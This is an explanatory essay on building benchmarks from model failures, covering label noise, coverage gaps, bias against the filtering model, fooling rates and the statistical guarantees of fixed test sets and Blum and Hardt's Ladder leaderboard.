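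**Dropping disputed items** raises the quality of the remaining labels but may discard mostly good ones. In *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished, two sources of labels disagreed on 37.7% of the test. An estimated 93.5% of the disputed labels were right, compared with 99.3% of the undisputed ones, so removing the disputed items would raise label accuracy only from 97.1% to 99.3%. These estimates rest on 197 clips and one listener. Zhai and colleagues argue that leaving out valid questions mainly reduces coverage, whereas keeping flawed ones distorts scores. That is reasonable if the discarded questions resemble the rest, but if they are the hardest, removing them makes the test easier.

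**Correcting the score** avoids discarding anything. Solving the formula for measured accuracy for θ gives θ = (r − α)/(s − α), which recovers the true 98% from the measured 93.2% in the earlier example. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* points out, s and α must be known or estimated separately. Small errors in them matter a great deal for strong models. Taking s to be 0.97 instead of 0.95 would lower the estimate from 98% to 95.9%, which roughly doubles the apparent error rate. The correction also doesn't show which labels are bad, so it can't be used to clean the training data.

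Scoring a model against the distribution of human answers suits questions on which competent people disagree. If 60% of annotators answer "neutral" and 40% "entailment", a model would get full marks for assigning those probabilities, and annotators would look for examples where the model's probabilities are far from the human ones. But each example needs many labels. With ten annotators, the standard error on a 60% share is about 15 percentage points, and reducing it to five takes about 100 annotators. The method also does not suit questions with one right answer that few people know, because it would reward a model for reproducing common mistakes.

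**Choosing questions that are easy to check** prevents many disputes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) chose starting questions partly because it would be surprising for a leading model to fail them, but also required them to be simple to explain and solve. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Nearly anyone can check the answer, so a wrong label should be easy to catch. The five best models already get 96 to 98% of the questions right on a single attempt, and the design excludes every question that takes expertise to answer.

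## What a test built from failures leaves out

Even with perfect labels, a test made of one model's failures can omit much of the task. Coverage is the extent to which a test includes every kind of case the task requires. To assess it, evaluators need to ask whether the test contains each kind of case, whether it has enough examples of each to affect the score, and whether the annotators could have found such cases. For example, annotators who know only standard English will not write examples in dialect, even if the model often fails on them.

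A test can miss a failure because it has no examples of it, or because it has too few to change the overall score much. Both happened in an experiment in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (Yadav, 2026). A language model wrote 90 test conversations for an airline's automated customer service agent, and Yadav then damaged the agent in several ways. One change deleted a rule about cancelling within 24 hours, which none of the 90 conversations tested. Another removed the tool for cancelling reservations. Twelve conversations involved the tool, and the intact agent had passed eight of them. The damaged agent failed all twelve, but its overall score fell by only about eight points, less than the ten-point drop Yadav had chosen in advance as worth reporting.

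The same arithmetic applies to any test whose score is an average over its examples. If a test has N examples and a model passes b that require a particular skill, losing that skill completely can lower the model's score by at most b/N.

### Bowman and Dahl's argument

Shirali and colleagues' theory was a response to an objection from Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* They use "adversarial filtering" broadly, for any method that keeps the examples a model gets wrong, and include Dynabench. Their argument has five steps:

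1. A clearly higher score on a benchmark should be strong evidence that a model is better at the task.
2. For that, the benchmark must test the full range of skills the task requires.
3. A test built from failures keeps only examples that the model in the loop gets wrong.
4. That model has already mastered some of the required skills, so the test may contain no examples of them.
5. The test then no longer spans the task, and a higher score is weak evidence of a better model.

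The fourth step needs qualifying, because few models master a skill completely. If a share p of the task's cases require a skill, the model errs on a share e of those cases, and its overall risk is R, then those cases make up pe/R of the failures. For example, if a skill accounts for 10% of the task, the model errs on 1% of those cases, and its overall risk is 10%, then the skill supplies 1% of the failures, or ten examples in a test of 1,000. The test still covers the skill, but a later model that lost it entirely would lose at most one percentage point. Bowman and Dahl write only that selection "can" eliminate skills and tends to reduce diversity if left unchecked.

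The last step rests on the unstated assumption that the models being compared differ on the missing skills. New models do sometimes lose abilities that their predecessors had, which is the main reason to test those abilities again. *DynaSent* (2020) describes a sentiment benchmark whose organisers trained a second model partly on examples collected to challenge the first. On the test from that collection, the second model scored 81.4 against the first model's 33.3, on a measure averaged over three labels. It did worse on ordinary reviews, scoring 73.1 against 79.7 for Yelp and 72.5 against 76.6 for Amazon, a decline that the new test alone would not have shown. The organisers had also cut the amount of ordinary review data and adopted a more coherent definition of "neutral", so the new examples may not have caused the decline.

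### Ten skills and three models

Suppose a task requires ten equally common skills. Model A is perfect on eight of them and right half the time on the other two. Model B is right half the time on those eight and 80% of the time on the other two. Model C has the same accuracy as A on every skill. Within each skill, B's and C's mistakes are independent of A's.

| | Whole task | A's failures | Equal mix of both |
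|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Model B | 56% | 80% | 68% |
| Model C | 90% | 50% | 70% |

All of A's failures involve the two skills it finds hard, so a test made of them leaves out the eight skills B is poor at. B scores 80% on this test and A scores zero. If half of the test is ordinary data, B still leads by 23 points. A scores higher than B only when failures make up less than about 30% of the test.

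Part of A's deficit arises because A gets all of its own failures wrong by definition. Model C doesn't have this handicap, so comparing it with B isolates the effect of coverage. C scores 34 points higher than B on the task but 30 points lower on A's failures. In the equal mix, C leads by only two points, because the eight skills make up 80% of the task but 40% of the mix.

### Which kinds of reasoning Adversarial NLI contains

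Few real benchmarks come with a list of the skills they test, but Adversarial NLI has one. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), a linguist spent several hundred hours recording which kinds of reasoning, often more than one, a person needs to label each of the 3,200 development examples correctly. All of these examples are verified model errors. A second expert annotated 200 of them and agreed with 92% of the linguist's decisions on the broad categories.

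| Share of examples that require | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, including dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic inferences, such as negation and comparison | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Working out what names and pronouns refer to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky wording or implied meaning | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Outside facts or judgments of plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

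All five categories appear in every round, so nothing is missing at this level of detail. Their shares change, however, and the share of numerical examples halves, which looks like what Bowman and Dahl predict. Williams and colleagues suggest that the second round's model may have improved on numbers after training on the first round's examples. But the share fell by only 2.3 points between those rounds, which could easily be chance with 1,000 examples in each. The model also hadn't become especially good at numbers. On first-round examples, it gave the right label an average probability of 0.68 when the example involved numbers and 0.67 when it involved basic inferences.

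The share of examples in which numbers matter fell most in round 3, when the organisers added new kinds of text. Numbers matter in 39.7% of the examples based on Wikipedia, 17.2% of those based on news, 10.5% for how-to guides and 3.5% for fiction. The change in sources therefore seems to explain most of the decline.

The increase in basic inferences is better evidence that changing the model changes the test, because their share rose by almost ten percentage points between two rounds that both used Wikipedia. In a smaller sample, Nie and colleagues had also found that the share of inferences that depend on word meanings grew from 13% to 31% over the three rounds. But both analyses describe only the failures, so someone would have to apply the same categories to ordinary inference examples to find out which skills are underrepresented.

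### How annotators find failures

Shirali and colleagues' theory assumes ideal annotators who find every kind of failure, but real annotators have to think of each case, and they look where they have ideas, suitable material and a reason to look.

Annotators who write examples to fool a model quickly run out of ideas. In a pilot for *DynaSent*, workers wrote sentences from scratch to fool a sentiment model. Many noticed that the model failed when a sentence attributed an opinion to other people and then denied it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong." Dozens of examples used this trick, and individual workers found and repeated tricks of their own. Ideal annotators would produce such sentences only as often as they occur among the model's failures on real reviews.

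The source passages also affect what kinds of examples a test contains. Adversarial NLI, for instance, has numerical examples partly because its first-round passages were the opening lines of Wikipedia entries, which are full of dates.

Workers who earn bonuses for model errors have an incentive to reuse a trick that works. Wallace and colleagues asked each worker for ten hypotheses about the same paragraph, because workers then understood the model better and wrote harder examples. That familiarity probably also leads people back to weaknesses they already know. Even when the model stayed the same, the rate at which workers fooled it varied between rounds, because some workers were better at it than others. Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to find many more errors than crowdworkers do. The contents of a test built from failures therefore depend on who searched for them as well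 as on the model.

The starting distribution D₀ can have gaps for similar reasons. According to Bowman and Dahl, crowdworkers tend to produce repetitive, easy cases, while experts favour phenomena that their field already studies. A product's users ask questions that reflect what they think it can do. Shirali and colleagues allow D₀ to give important kinds of case little or no weight.

Ideal annotators can fill these gaps because they search the whole target distribution D, but they add only cases the current model gets wrong. If D₀ lacks a kind of case and the model handles it correctly, the data will still contain no examples of it. If a later model fails on such cases, ideal annotators would report the failure in that round, but real annotators would first have to think of them. If nobody does, all three models in the vote may get these cases wrong, and the risk of the vote can then be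 as large as their share of D. The three-round bound doesn't rule this out because it assumes ideal annotators.

### The replies from Dynabench's founders

Kiela and colleagues deliberately focused on failures. They consider the average case much less interesting than the worst case, which systems must handle if people rely on them in critical settings. This is a good reason to search for failures. The operator of a medical helpline doesn't need a representative sample to learn that a classifier misses emergencies. But one model's failures show only where that model does worst, and another model may do worst on different inputs. In the example with ten skills, B is worst at the eight skills that the test omits.

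Kiela and colleagues concede that unnatural data is "a real risk" and recommend combining adversarial examples with ordinary ones, preferably from natural sources, for both training and testing. They cite *Beat the AI*, a question-answering project in which training only on adversarial questions hurt performance on ordinary ones, while training on both preserved it. For testing, separate scores for adversarial and ordinary examples are more informative than a combined score. B and C look almost equal on a combined score, but separate scores would show that C is much better at the whole task and much worse at the two hard skills.

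Prompts can widen the range of sentences workers write. In the other half of the *DynaSent* pilot, workers received a sentence from a real review and edited it until it fooled the model. Their sentences were longer, closer to naturally occurring ones and more varied in vocabulary. The vocabulary comparison used five words from each sentence, so length can't explain that difference. The organisers then stopped asking for sentences from scratch and kept those already written that way out of the test.

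The organisers had used no writers in the first round. A program searched about eight million Yelp reviews for sentences that the model judged positive in one-star reviews or negative in five-star reviews. Half of the sentences came from this search, and people then labelled all of them. This method is closer to what the theory's annotators do, since the reviewers weren't trying to fool the model, but it favours failures that conflict with the star rating. The organisers also kept enough correctly classified sentences in the test for the model to score exactly at chance, with a third of its answers right, so the test includes some examples of what the model could already do.

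Kiela and colleagues also want to keep earlier data. They compare the rounds to software tests, which programmers keep when they write new ones, and recommend evaluating models on every round and on any good static test set, perhaps with more weight on recent rounds. Evaluating on every round tests for skills that some earlier model in the loop lacked. The rounds leave out any skill that all those models had from the beginning, so only a static set can test for it.

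Using several models in the loop helps if their strengths differ. If A and B each supplied half of the failures in the example, the eight skills would make up about 45% of the test instead of none. Similar models add less. Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between the predictions of the RoBERTa models from the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI.

Kiela and colleagues expect annotators to correct any remaining bias "in the limit" by exploiting it. That requires annotators to find the weakness and builders to give it enough weight, which never happens for case 1 in the theory's bad sequence. Wallace and colleagues measured somewhat greater variety over 20 rounds. This addresses the worry that writers will settle on a few tricks, but it doesn't show that the data still covered skills the model had mastered.

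### Automated searches for failures

Programs can try far more cases than people, but a program that looks only for failures tends to keep testing cases similar to those that have already failed. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, tested the safety of several language models and the reliability of in-car assistants that handle navigation and controls. Their program combined features such as topic, politeness, slang and misspellings, and a language model turned each combination into a request. The program then built new combinations from those that produced the worst responses. In two hours of safety tests on GPT-4o, it found an average of 216 failures, compared with 77 for random combinations.

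To compare variety, Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all methods, grouped similar ones into clusters, and measured the share of clusters that an equally large sample from each method reached. Searching only for failures reached 72% on average, and random testing reached 78%. A version of the search that also rewarded requests that differed from earlier failures reached 78% too, but it found only 114 failures in the GPT-4o tests. Equal samples put the failure-only search at a disadvantage because it found more failures in total, and the full set may cover more clusters. The percentages also leave out any kind of failure that no method found.

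Repeating a test has a similar limit when the test is a conversation with an agent. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026), restarting the same conversations exposed failures in fewer and fewer new tasks. Steering the simulated user towards different replies partway through a conversation exposed failures in tasks that the restarts had missed.

Some published "coverage" figures measure how often examples cause failures rather than how varied the examples are. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) reports 0.917 for its method of generating difficult cases and 0.677 for ordinary adversarial generation. Each figure is the share of examples that caused a failure under at least one of four sets of rules, so a hundred copies of one such example would score 1.0.

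All of these searches measure the range of failures, but not whether a test still includes what models do well. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) includes both failures and successes in a benchmark of questions about meeting transcripts. The program that built it favours kinds of reasoning on which assistants have failed before, while still trying neglected ones. It found failures in 7.1% of its questions, compared with 2.9% of random questions. Three of the eight types of failure (overconfident paraphrases, unjustified quantities and statements attributed to the wrong speaker) accounted for more than 60% of the failures. The benchmark includes 1,047 failures and 1,962 questions that the assistants answered well and that required demanding reasoning, so a later model that loses one of these abilities can lose points. But the search chose these questions too,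 and simple requests may still be much rarer in the benchmark than in real meetings.

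## What scores and rankings on such a test mean

A benchmark score can be evidence for a level ("this model errs on 5% of cases"), an order ("B is better than A") or a skill ("this model can judge what follows from a text"). Koyejo points out in *Compass and certificate* that a score can be good evidence for one of these but not another. For example, a test may reliably show which of two models is better even if nobody should trust the scores themselves.

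The requirements are clearest for claims about a model's level of performance. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the test examples must be independent of the models, drawn at random from one population, and numerous enough. A test made of model A's failures is not independent of A, because A's answers determined which examples it contains. For any other model, the test is at best a random sample of A's failures, not of the target distribution D. A claim about a skill also requires that the test repres
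 the skill well and that other reasonable tests of the skill give similar results.

Gaps in coverage mainly weaken claims about skills. Claims about scores and rankings have a further problem, which would remain even if A's failures involved every skill.

### What A's failures reveal about B

Let a be A's risk on D. Let p be the share of A's failures that B also gets wrong, and q the share of A's successes that B gets wrong. Then

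R(B, D) = a·p + (1 − a)·q.

A test made of A's failures measures p, B's error rate on those cases, but not q, B's error rate on the cases A gets right. If A errs on 10% of cases and B errs on 10% of those, these shared errors contribute 1% to B's overall risk. Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, B's overall risk could be anywhere from 1% to 91% with the same test score of 90%. A larger test only measures p more precisely. Using a better model in the loop widens the range. If A errs on 2% of cases, B's risk could be anywhere from 0.2% to 98.2% with the same score.

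The test scores also don't settle which model is better overall. B is better than A only if it corrects more errors than it adds, so q must be below a(1 − p)/(1 − a). In the first example this limit is 10%, so B is the worse model if it gets more than 10% of the cases A gets right wrong, even though B scores 90% on the test and A scores 0%. With a = 2%, the limit falls to 1.8%.

Comparing two models that annotators did not try to fool avoids A's automatic zero, but the test still leaves out the cases A gets right. If A fails on 10% of D (a = 10%), a model that leads by 50 points on those failures has only five points less risk on D from them. Doing about 5.6 points worse than the other model on the remaining 90% of cases cancels that advantage.

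In practice q is rarely extreme, since cases that are easy for one competent model tend to be easy for others too. *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark on describing time series, provides a check on this. It divided questions by whether Qwen 2.5 Omni answered them correctly, then tested five other models on both groups.

| | Questions Qwen got right | Questions Qwen got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL 2.5 | 72% | 43% |
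| Idefics 2 | 65% | 46% |
| Phi-4 | 61% | 46% |
| Llama-3.2 | 54% | 49% |
| SmolVLM | 53% | 48% |

All five models did worse on the questions Qwen failed, and the paper reasonably concludes that these questions are harder in general. But the order of the models nearly reverses. Someone who saw only the scores on these questions would choose Llama-3.2, which is 18 points behind InternVL on the questions Qwen got right. The scores on the questions Qwen failed span only six points, so their exact order means little, but they don't show InternVL's large lead on the other questions.

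A stronger model can also answer many of the questions that a weaker one gets wrong. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges and tried to remove those that a model could answer without reading the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the four options, in eight random orders, and Ovcharov dropped the questions it got right at least five times. Without seeing the question, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

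Ovcharov tested 18 models other than Haiku on the remaining questions and corrected for their preferences for certain answer positions. Four still did clearly better than chance, while the other 14 stayed within about three points of it. Haiku's failures therefore predicted the results of most models, but not of the strongest ones. GPT-5.6 could answer half of the cleaned exam without reading the questions, so Haiku's inability to guess the answers was poor evidence that people and models had to read the questions to answer them.

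### The incentive to err differently

Because the test doesn't measure q, a team can top the leaderboard with a model that makes fewer errors than A or one that merely makes different errors. Bowman and Dahl warn that this encourages models that are "different without being better". For example, a team could avoid all the data used to pretrain A, so that its model is less likely to share A's peculiar mistakes.

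Two models with the same accuracy on D can score very differently on a test made of A's failures. Suppose both err on 10% of D, as A does. One shares 80% of A's errors and scores 20% on the test. The other makes its errors independently of A's and scores 90%. The 70-point gap reflects only how much each model's errors overlap with A's.

Further rounds reduce this advantage but don't remove it. If annotators collect the second model's errors in a later round, a test that includes both rounds will penalise it as well as A, and the advantage will pass to whichever model differs from both.

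### Filtering a test with 18 different models

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how much a test depends on the model used to select its examples. They used adversarial filtering, which is easy to repeat many times because it needs no new examples. The 18 pretrained models ranged from 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters and included versions of BERT, RoBERTa and the stronger DeBERTa. The four datasets were SNLI and MNLI for inference, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA for multiple-choice commonsense questions.

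Each model took a turn as the adversary, the model that determines which examples count as easy:

1. Train the adversary on a small part of the training data and record its internal representation of every example.
2. Train many simple classifiers on these representations, each on a different random part of the training data.
3. Remove the test examples that a large enough share of these classifiers gets right.
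4. Repeat with the remaining data until a round removes few examples.

Phang and colleagues then separately trained all 18 models on the full task and scored each on every filtered test. They averaged the results over several training and filtering runs.

**Filtering lowered scores, and stronger adversaries lowered them further.** Most models scored between 80 and 90% on the complete MNLI test. On the version filtered with the strongest DeBERTa, none exceeded 45%, and guessing would yield about 33%. Scores dropped less on the two common-sense datasets, where most models stayed far above chance. The very weakest models, however, sometimes did slightly better as the adversary got stronger.

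On SNLI and MNLI, strong adversaries greatly changed the order of the models. On the common-sense datasets, models that did well on the full test still tended to rank higher, but their exact order depended on the adversary.

Almost every model ranked lower on the test it had filtered as the adversary, usually by several places, and none ranked higher. The scored version of each model was trained separately from the version that filtered the test, so the drop can't come only from reusing the answers used to select the test. The drop seems to affect any model built on the same pretrained base as the adversary.

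Five people had labelled each SNLI and MNLI test example. Their agreement on the examples that remained after filtering was lower when the adversary was stronger, while their agreement on the examples removed first was always high. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. In all three cases, comparisons between models come to depend on the labels that annotators disputed most.

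The paper also suggests that rankings may be unstable because a stronger adversary leaves a larger share of examples that are too hard for every model, so more of each score comes from guessing. On the heavily filtered inference tests, all 18 models scored between about 35 and 45%, and models next to each other in the ranking differed by only 0.6 points on average. If 1,000 examples remained, the difference between two models with independent errors would have a standard error of about two points. Chance alone would then change the rankings a great deal, even if the test were not unfair to any particular model.

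Chance probably explains much of the change in rankings, but not why models rank lower on tests built against them. Chance can only lower a model that starts at the top, but it should raise a model in the middle about as often as it lowers it, and no model rose on the test built against it.

A smaller study in the same paper tested models on examples that people had written to fool a model. After training on SNLI and MNLI, about half of the models scored at chance on ANLI's first round, while the stronger ones did significantly better. On the second and third rounds, only the largest DeBERTa models rose clearly above chance. RoBERTa-Large, the type of model that annotators had tried to fool in those rounds, scored markedly below chance. The disadvantage carried over even though it had not trained on the same data as the models the annotators faced.

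AdversarialQA contains three sets of questions. People wrote one to fool BiDAF, an older model, one to fool BERT-Large and one to fool RoBERTa-Large. The sets aimed at stronger models were harder for all 18 models tested, and the targeted models again seemed to do somewhat worse than the others. Only two of the three targets, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, were among those 18, so Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about how much worse targeted models do. They advise against judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model used to build it.

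### Benchmarks filtered by panels of language models

Newer benchmarks often use a panel of language models to select questions. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that being on the panel can't help a model. Suppose a benchmark keeps a question if fewer than half of the panel solve it. When a model's vote decides the outcome, it either keeps a question the model failed or removes one it solved, so the vote never raises the model's score on the remaining questions. The proof assumes that the same answers are used for voting and scoring.

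Li measured this penalty by drawing random panels from archived results. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the penalty was 4.07 points with eight models on the panel and 0.39 with 96. On MMLU questions, it fell from 6.48 points with eight models to 1.03 with 64. A large panel mostly removes the effect of a model's own vote, but the additional penalty from related models on the panel did not shrink in the same way. This limits what ANLI gained by using several versions of RoBERTa in its later rounds.

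The panel's makeup also affected the scores of related models that did not vote. When four of the eight models on the panel came from one family, that family's other models scored 0.66 points lower on the selected tasks than when the panel included only one model from the family.

When a test is built from cases that a model failed, part of that model's penalty is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be less extreme when repeated. Suppose model A always fails on 5% of cases and fails half the time on another 10%. Its error rate is 10%, and about half of its failures in any run are bad luck. If A runs again on the cases it failed, it will get about 25% of them right without having changed. A retrained model that scores 25% on those cases may therefore be no better than A.

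One of Li's experiments comes close to measuring this, though it wasn't designed to. Li used the panel's answers to one version of the BigCodeBench prompts as votes, then scored the same models on their answers to a shorter version. With eight models on the panel, the penalty fell from 4.05 points to 1.24. Most of the penalty came from the particular answers used as votes, and about a third reflected something more lasting. This split is only approximate because the shorter prompts also change the task somewhat. Still, it suggests that rerunning a model before scoring it would remove only part of the penalty.

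Li used MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, to test the effect of filtering on a real benchmark. Its makers had removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Li had separate MMLU results for five of those models. On the remaining questions, the five scored on average 1.68 points lower than expected from their overall accuracy, based on similar models that weren't used in the filtering. The shortfall was 5.4 points for Llama-2-13b and 2.0 for Llama-2-7b, while Yi-6B scored about a point higher than expected.

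The next table shows how often the order of two models on the selected questions differed from their order on the full set.

| Models compared | Pairs | Pairs that changed order | Expected from random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro: five selecting models and 70 unrelated ones | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 |
| The same, only models scoring at least 30% on the selected questions | 595 | 7 | 1–8 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard: all models | 11,628 | 935 | 615–975 |

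Most of the changes in order on MMLU involved models that scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Among models that scored above 30%, the order was about as stable as on a random subset, though Li chose that cut-off after seeing the results. When Li added 79 descendants of the selecting models, 36 reversals were too large to attribute to chance. In all 36, the model that lost its lead descended from Llama-2, whose family had held four of the eight votes.

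Both findings by Phang and colleagues therefore reappear in language models. Scores near chance produce unstable rankings, and selecting questions that certain models get wrong penalises those models and some related ones. The penalty is modest when a large panel of models is used for selection, but a model scores zero on a test built from its own failures. The models used to screen questions for Humanity's Last Exam faced the same handicap on its exact-answer questions. Li's MMLU results come from older open models and reflect a later review of MMLU-Pro's questions, so they don't show how large the penalty would be for the leading models of 2026.

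### How often people fool a model

Dynabench's founders also proposed the fooling rate, a score that doesn't require a test set. It is the number of verified model errors divided by the number of examples that annotators wrote. Because annotators target each model directly, no model is scored on a test built from another model's failures. Kiela and colleagues expected the rate to fall as models improved.

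But the rate also depends on what annotators choose to try. Suppose a sentiment model misclassifies 30% of sarcastic reviews and 2% of all others. If sarcastic reviews make up 5% of D, the model's risk is 3.4%. If annotators devote 80% of their attempts to sarcasm, they fool the model in 24.4% of attempts.

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) showed how much working conditions matter. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to different ways of writing questions about Wikipedia passages and checked all the questions against the same ELECTRA model. Some workers wrote ordinary questions. Others saw ELECTRA's answers and earned a bonus for each verified error. A third group had the same bonus and also used a program that suggested questions ELECTRA had got wrong.

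| | Fooling rate | Median seconds per question | Minutes per verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 0.63% | 57 | 192 |
| ELECTRA's answers and a bonus | 1.86% | 62 | 81 |
| The same, with suggested questions and answers | 9.53% | 56 | 13 |

The highest rate is 15 times the lowest, although the model never changed. Someone who saw only the rates might think they came from three very different models.

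How often people fool a model also depends on their skill and patience. In a 2022 contest on Dynabench, a team of linguists and computer scientists from the University of Texas fooled a question-answering model with 62% of 100 questions, before the organisers' final check. The team first tested a list of grammatical and logical tricks, then used those that worked best (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022, *longhorns at DADC 2022*). The members spent five to ten minutes on a passage, skipped unpromising ones and wrote several questions for good ones. They also had the impression that larger groups did better. Bartolo and colleagues may have used a different model, so the gap between 62% and their 1.86% can't be attributed to the people alone. But skipping passages on which the model is hard to fool raises the rate for any model.

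Differences in how studies verify and count examples add to the uncertainty. Bartolo and colleagues report a lower fooling rate than the 8.8% an earlier study found for a RoBERTa model. They attribute the difference partly to ELECTRA's greater robustness and partly to stricter checks of the questions, but can't say how much each contributed. Kiela and colleagues list a fooling rate of 33% for Dynabench's inference task. Nearly all of its 170,294 examples seem to come from ANLI's first three rounds, but Nie and colleagues reported rates between 8 and 18% for those rounds. The two papers must have counted errors or examples differently.

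### Comparing one round with the next

Both the model and the annotators' habits change between rounds. In the sentiment example, suppose training on the collected reviews halves the model's errors on sarcasm. Annotators then discover that it misjudges 30% of reviews in dialect, as the old model did, and they shift their attempts to dialect. The fooling rate stays at about 24% although the model has improved. The rate could also fall without any improvement in the model if skilled annotators left or the bonus shrank.

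Test scores from different rounds are also hard to compare, because each round's test contains examples that a different model got wrong. If a model scores 70% on one round and 50% on the next, the second test may simply be harder.

Kiela and colleagues reply that researchers already cope with changing tests. The translation contest WMT has used new test sets over the years, and nobody expects scores from 2014 and 2016 to be comparable. Dynabench could also store the models and automatically score them on every new round. Old and new models would then be tested on the same examples, so their scores could be compared.

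Comparisons within a round can still be unfair, because the test consists of examples that one of the ranked models got wrong. WMT's new test sets are not built this way. Kiela and colleagues suggest collecting examples against several models with different designs, which would spread the disadvantage among them. In 2021 they did not consider the problem serious, since ANLI's results did not differ dramatically between models, but Phang and colleagues later found that RoBERTa scored below chance on two of ANLI's rounds.

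Kiela and colleagues concede that nobody can account for models that don't exist yet. They assume that a varied group of good current models will have weaknesses similar enough to those of future models. Ovcharov's results count against relying on a single model in this way, since GPT-5.6 could guess half of the answers that Haiku could not. It is unknown whether a varied group would have predicted GPT-5.6's performance better.

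Comparing several models at the same time would be a fairer use of fooling rates. Bowman and Dahl, who otherwise oppose tests built from failures, suggest occasional competitions that measure how hard it is to find valid errors in each of several systems. If the organisers randomly assigned annotators from one pool to the models, with equal pay and time, differences in the annotators' skill would average out. The competition would need many questions if fooling rates were as low as those Bartolo and colleagues reported. Distinguishing a rate of 1.9% from one of 1.5% takes more than 8,000 questions per model.

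## What a fixed test set guarantees by comparison

People who build a static benchmark choose its test examples without looking at any model's answers. Scores therefore don't depend on which model annotators tried to fool or how hard they tried, and a simple formula gives a bound on how far a score is likely to be from the model's true performance.

### The holdout bound

A holdout set is a test set that builders keep apart from the training data. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the standard bound for such a set. Suppose it has n examples, drawn independently from one distribution, and k models existed before anyone drew them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one model's score is more than m away from its true accuracy is at most 2·exp(−2m²n). Adding this up over all the models limits the chance that at least one score is off by more than m:

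probability ≤ 2k · exp(−2m²n).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving gives m = √(ln(40k) / 2n). The table shows this margin in percentage points.

| Models fixed in advance | 1,000 test examples | 10,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4 | 3.0 |

With a fixed test set of 10,000 examples, at 95% confidence, one model's score is within about 1.4 points of its true accuracy, and the scores of 1,000 models are all within about 2.3 points of theirs. This margin grows slowly because it depends only on the logarithm of the number of models. The guarantee holds for any data distribution and any kind of model.

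A fixed test set can make comparisons between two models more precise, because both answer the same examples. If two models each err independently on 10% of 10,000 examples, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.42 points. If they share most of their errors, so that exactly one of them is right on only 4% of the examples, the standard error is 0.2 points.

The bound is less useful for rare cases. If emergencies make up 2% of a helpline's messages, a random test of 10,000 messages contains about 200 of them, and the margin for a model's accuracy on emergencies is 9.6 points. Reducing that margin to 1.4 points would take about 500,000 messages. Annotators who look for failures can find such cases much sooner.

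But a test built from failures breaks all three assumptions behind the bound. The first is that examples are drawn independently. Annotators often write several examples about one passage and reuse tricks that work. If they write in groups of ten, and a model's results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, then 1,000 examples measure accuracy about as precisely as 270 independent ones. Ideal annotators would draw examples independently, but the other two assumptions would still fail. The bound assumes a fixed target, whereas each round samples the failures of a different model. It also assumes that nobody chose the examples with the models in mind, but annotators who try to fool a model choose them that way.

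### When builders learn from earlier scores

Static benchmarks rarely meet the condition that the models exist before the test, because builders see a score, change the model and test again. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations, although textbooks have warned against this kind of reuse since 1973.

Blum and Hardt show how badly this can go with an attack on a test with yes-or-no labels:

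1. Submit k random lists of answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each example, give the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list is slightly better than chance on this particular test set, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 random lists, the vote should score about 57%, although its true accuracy is 50%. This seven-point error is three times the margin for 1,000 models fixed in advance. For k lists and n examples, the error grows roughly with √(k/n), so ten times as many submissions would about triple it.

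Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard called the Ladder. If a new submission beats the best score so far by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard publishes its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise it shows the old best score again, so builders can't learn from small fluctuations.

The proof works by counting the possible histories of the competition. With a step of five points, the best score can improve only about 20 times, and builders see the same number between improvements. That leaves few enough histories for the holdout bound to cover every model that could appear in any of them. The theorem guarantees only that the published best score is close to the true accuracy of the best submission so far, with no guarantee about the other submissions.

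The guarantee is also loose. For 10,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, the theorem gives a margin of about 16 points with the best choice of step, and about 19 points for a million submissions. It is useful because it holds for any strategy builders might use and hardly weakens as submissions accumulate. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) later found a randomized version whose error shrinks faster as the test set size n grows, in proportion to n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3).

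In experiments, the Ladder did much better than the theorem guarantees. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its step from the standard error of the difference between two submissions. Under a form of the attack adapted to the Ladder, its error was no larger than chance would produce among random submissions. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. The rankings hardly changed, so the Ladder did little harm in a contest where builders had not overfitted much.

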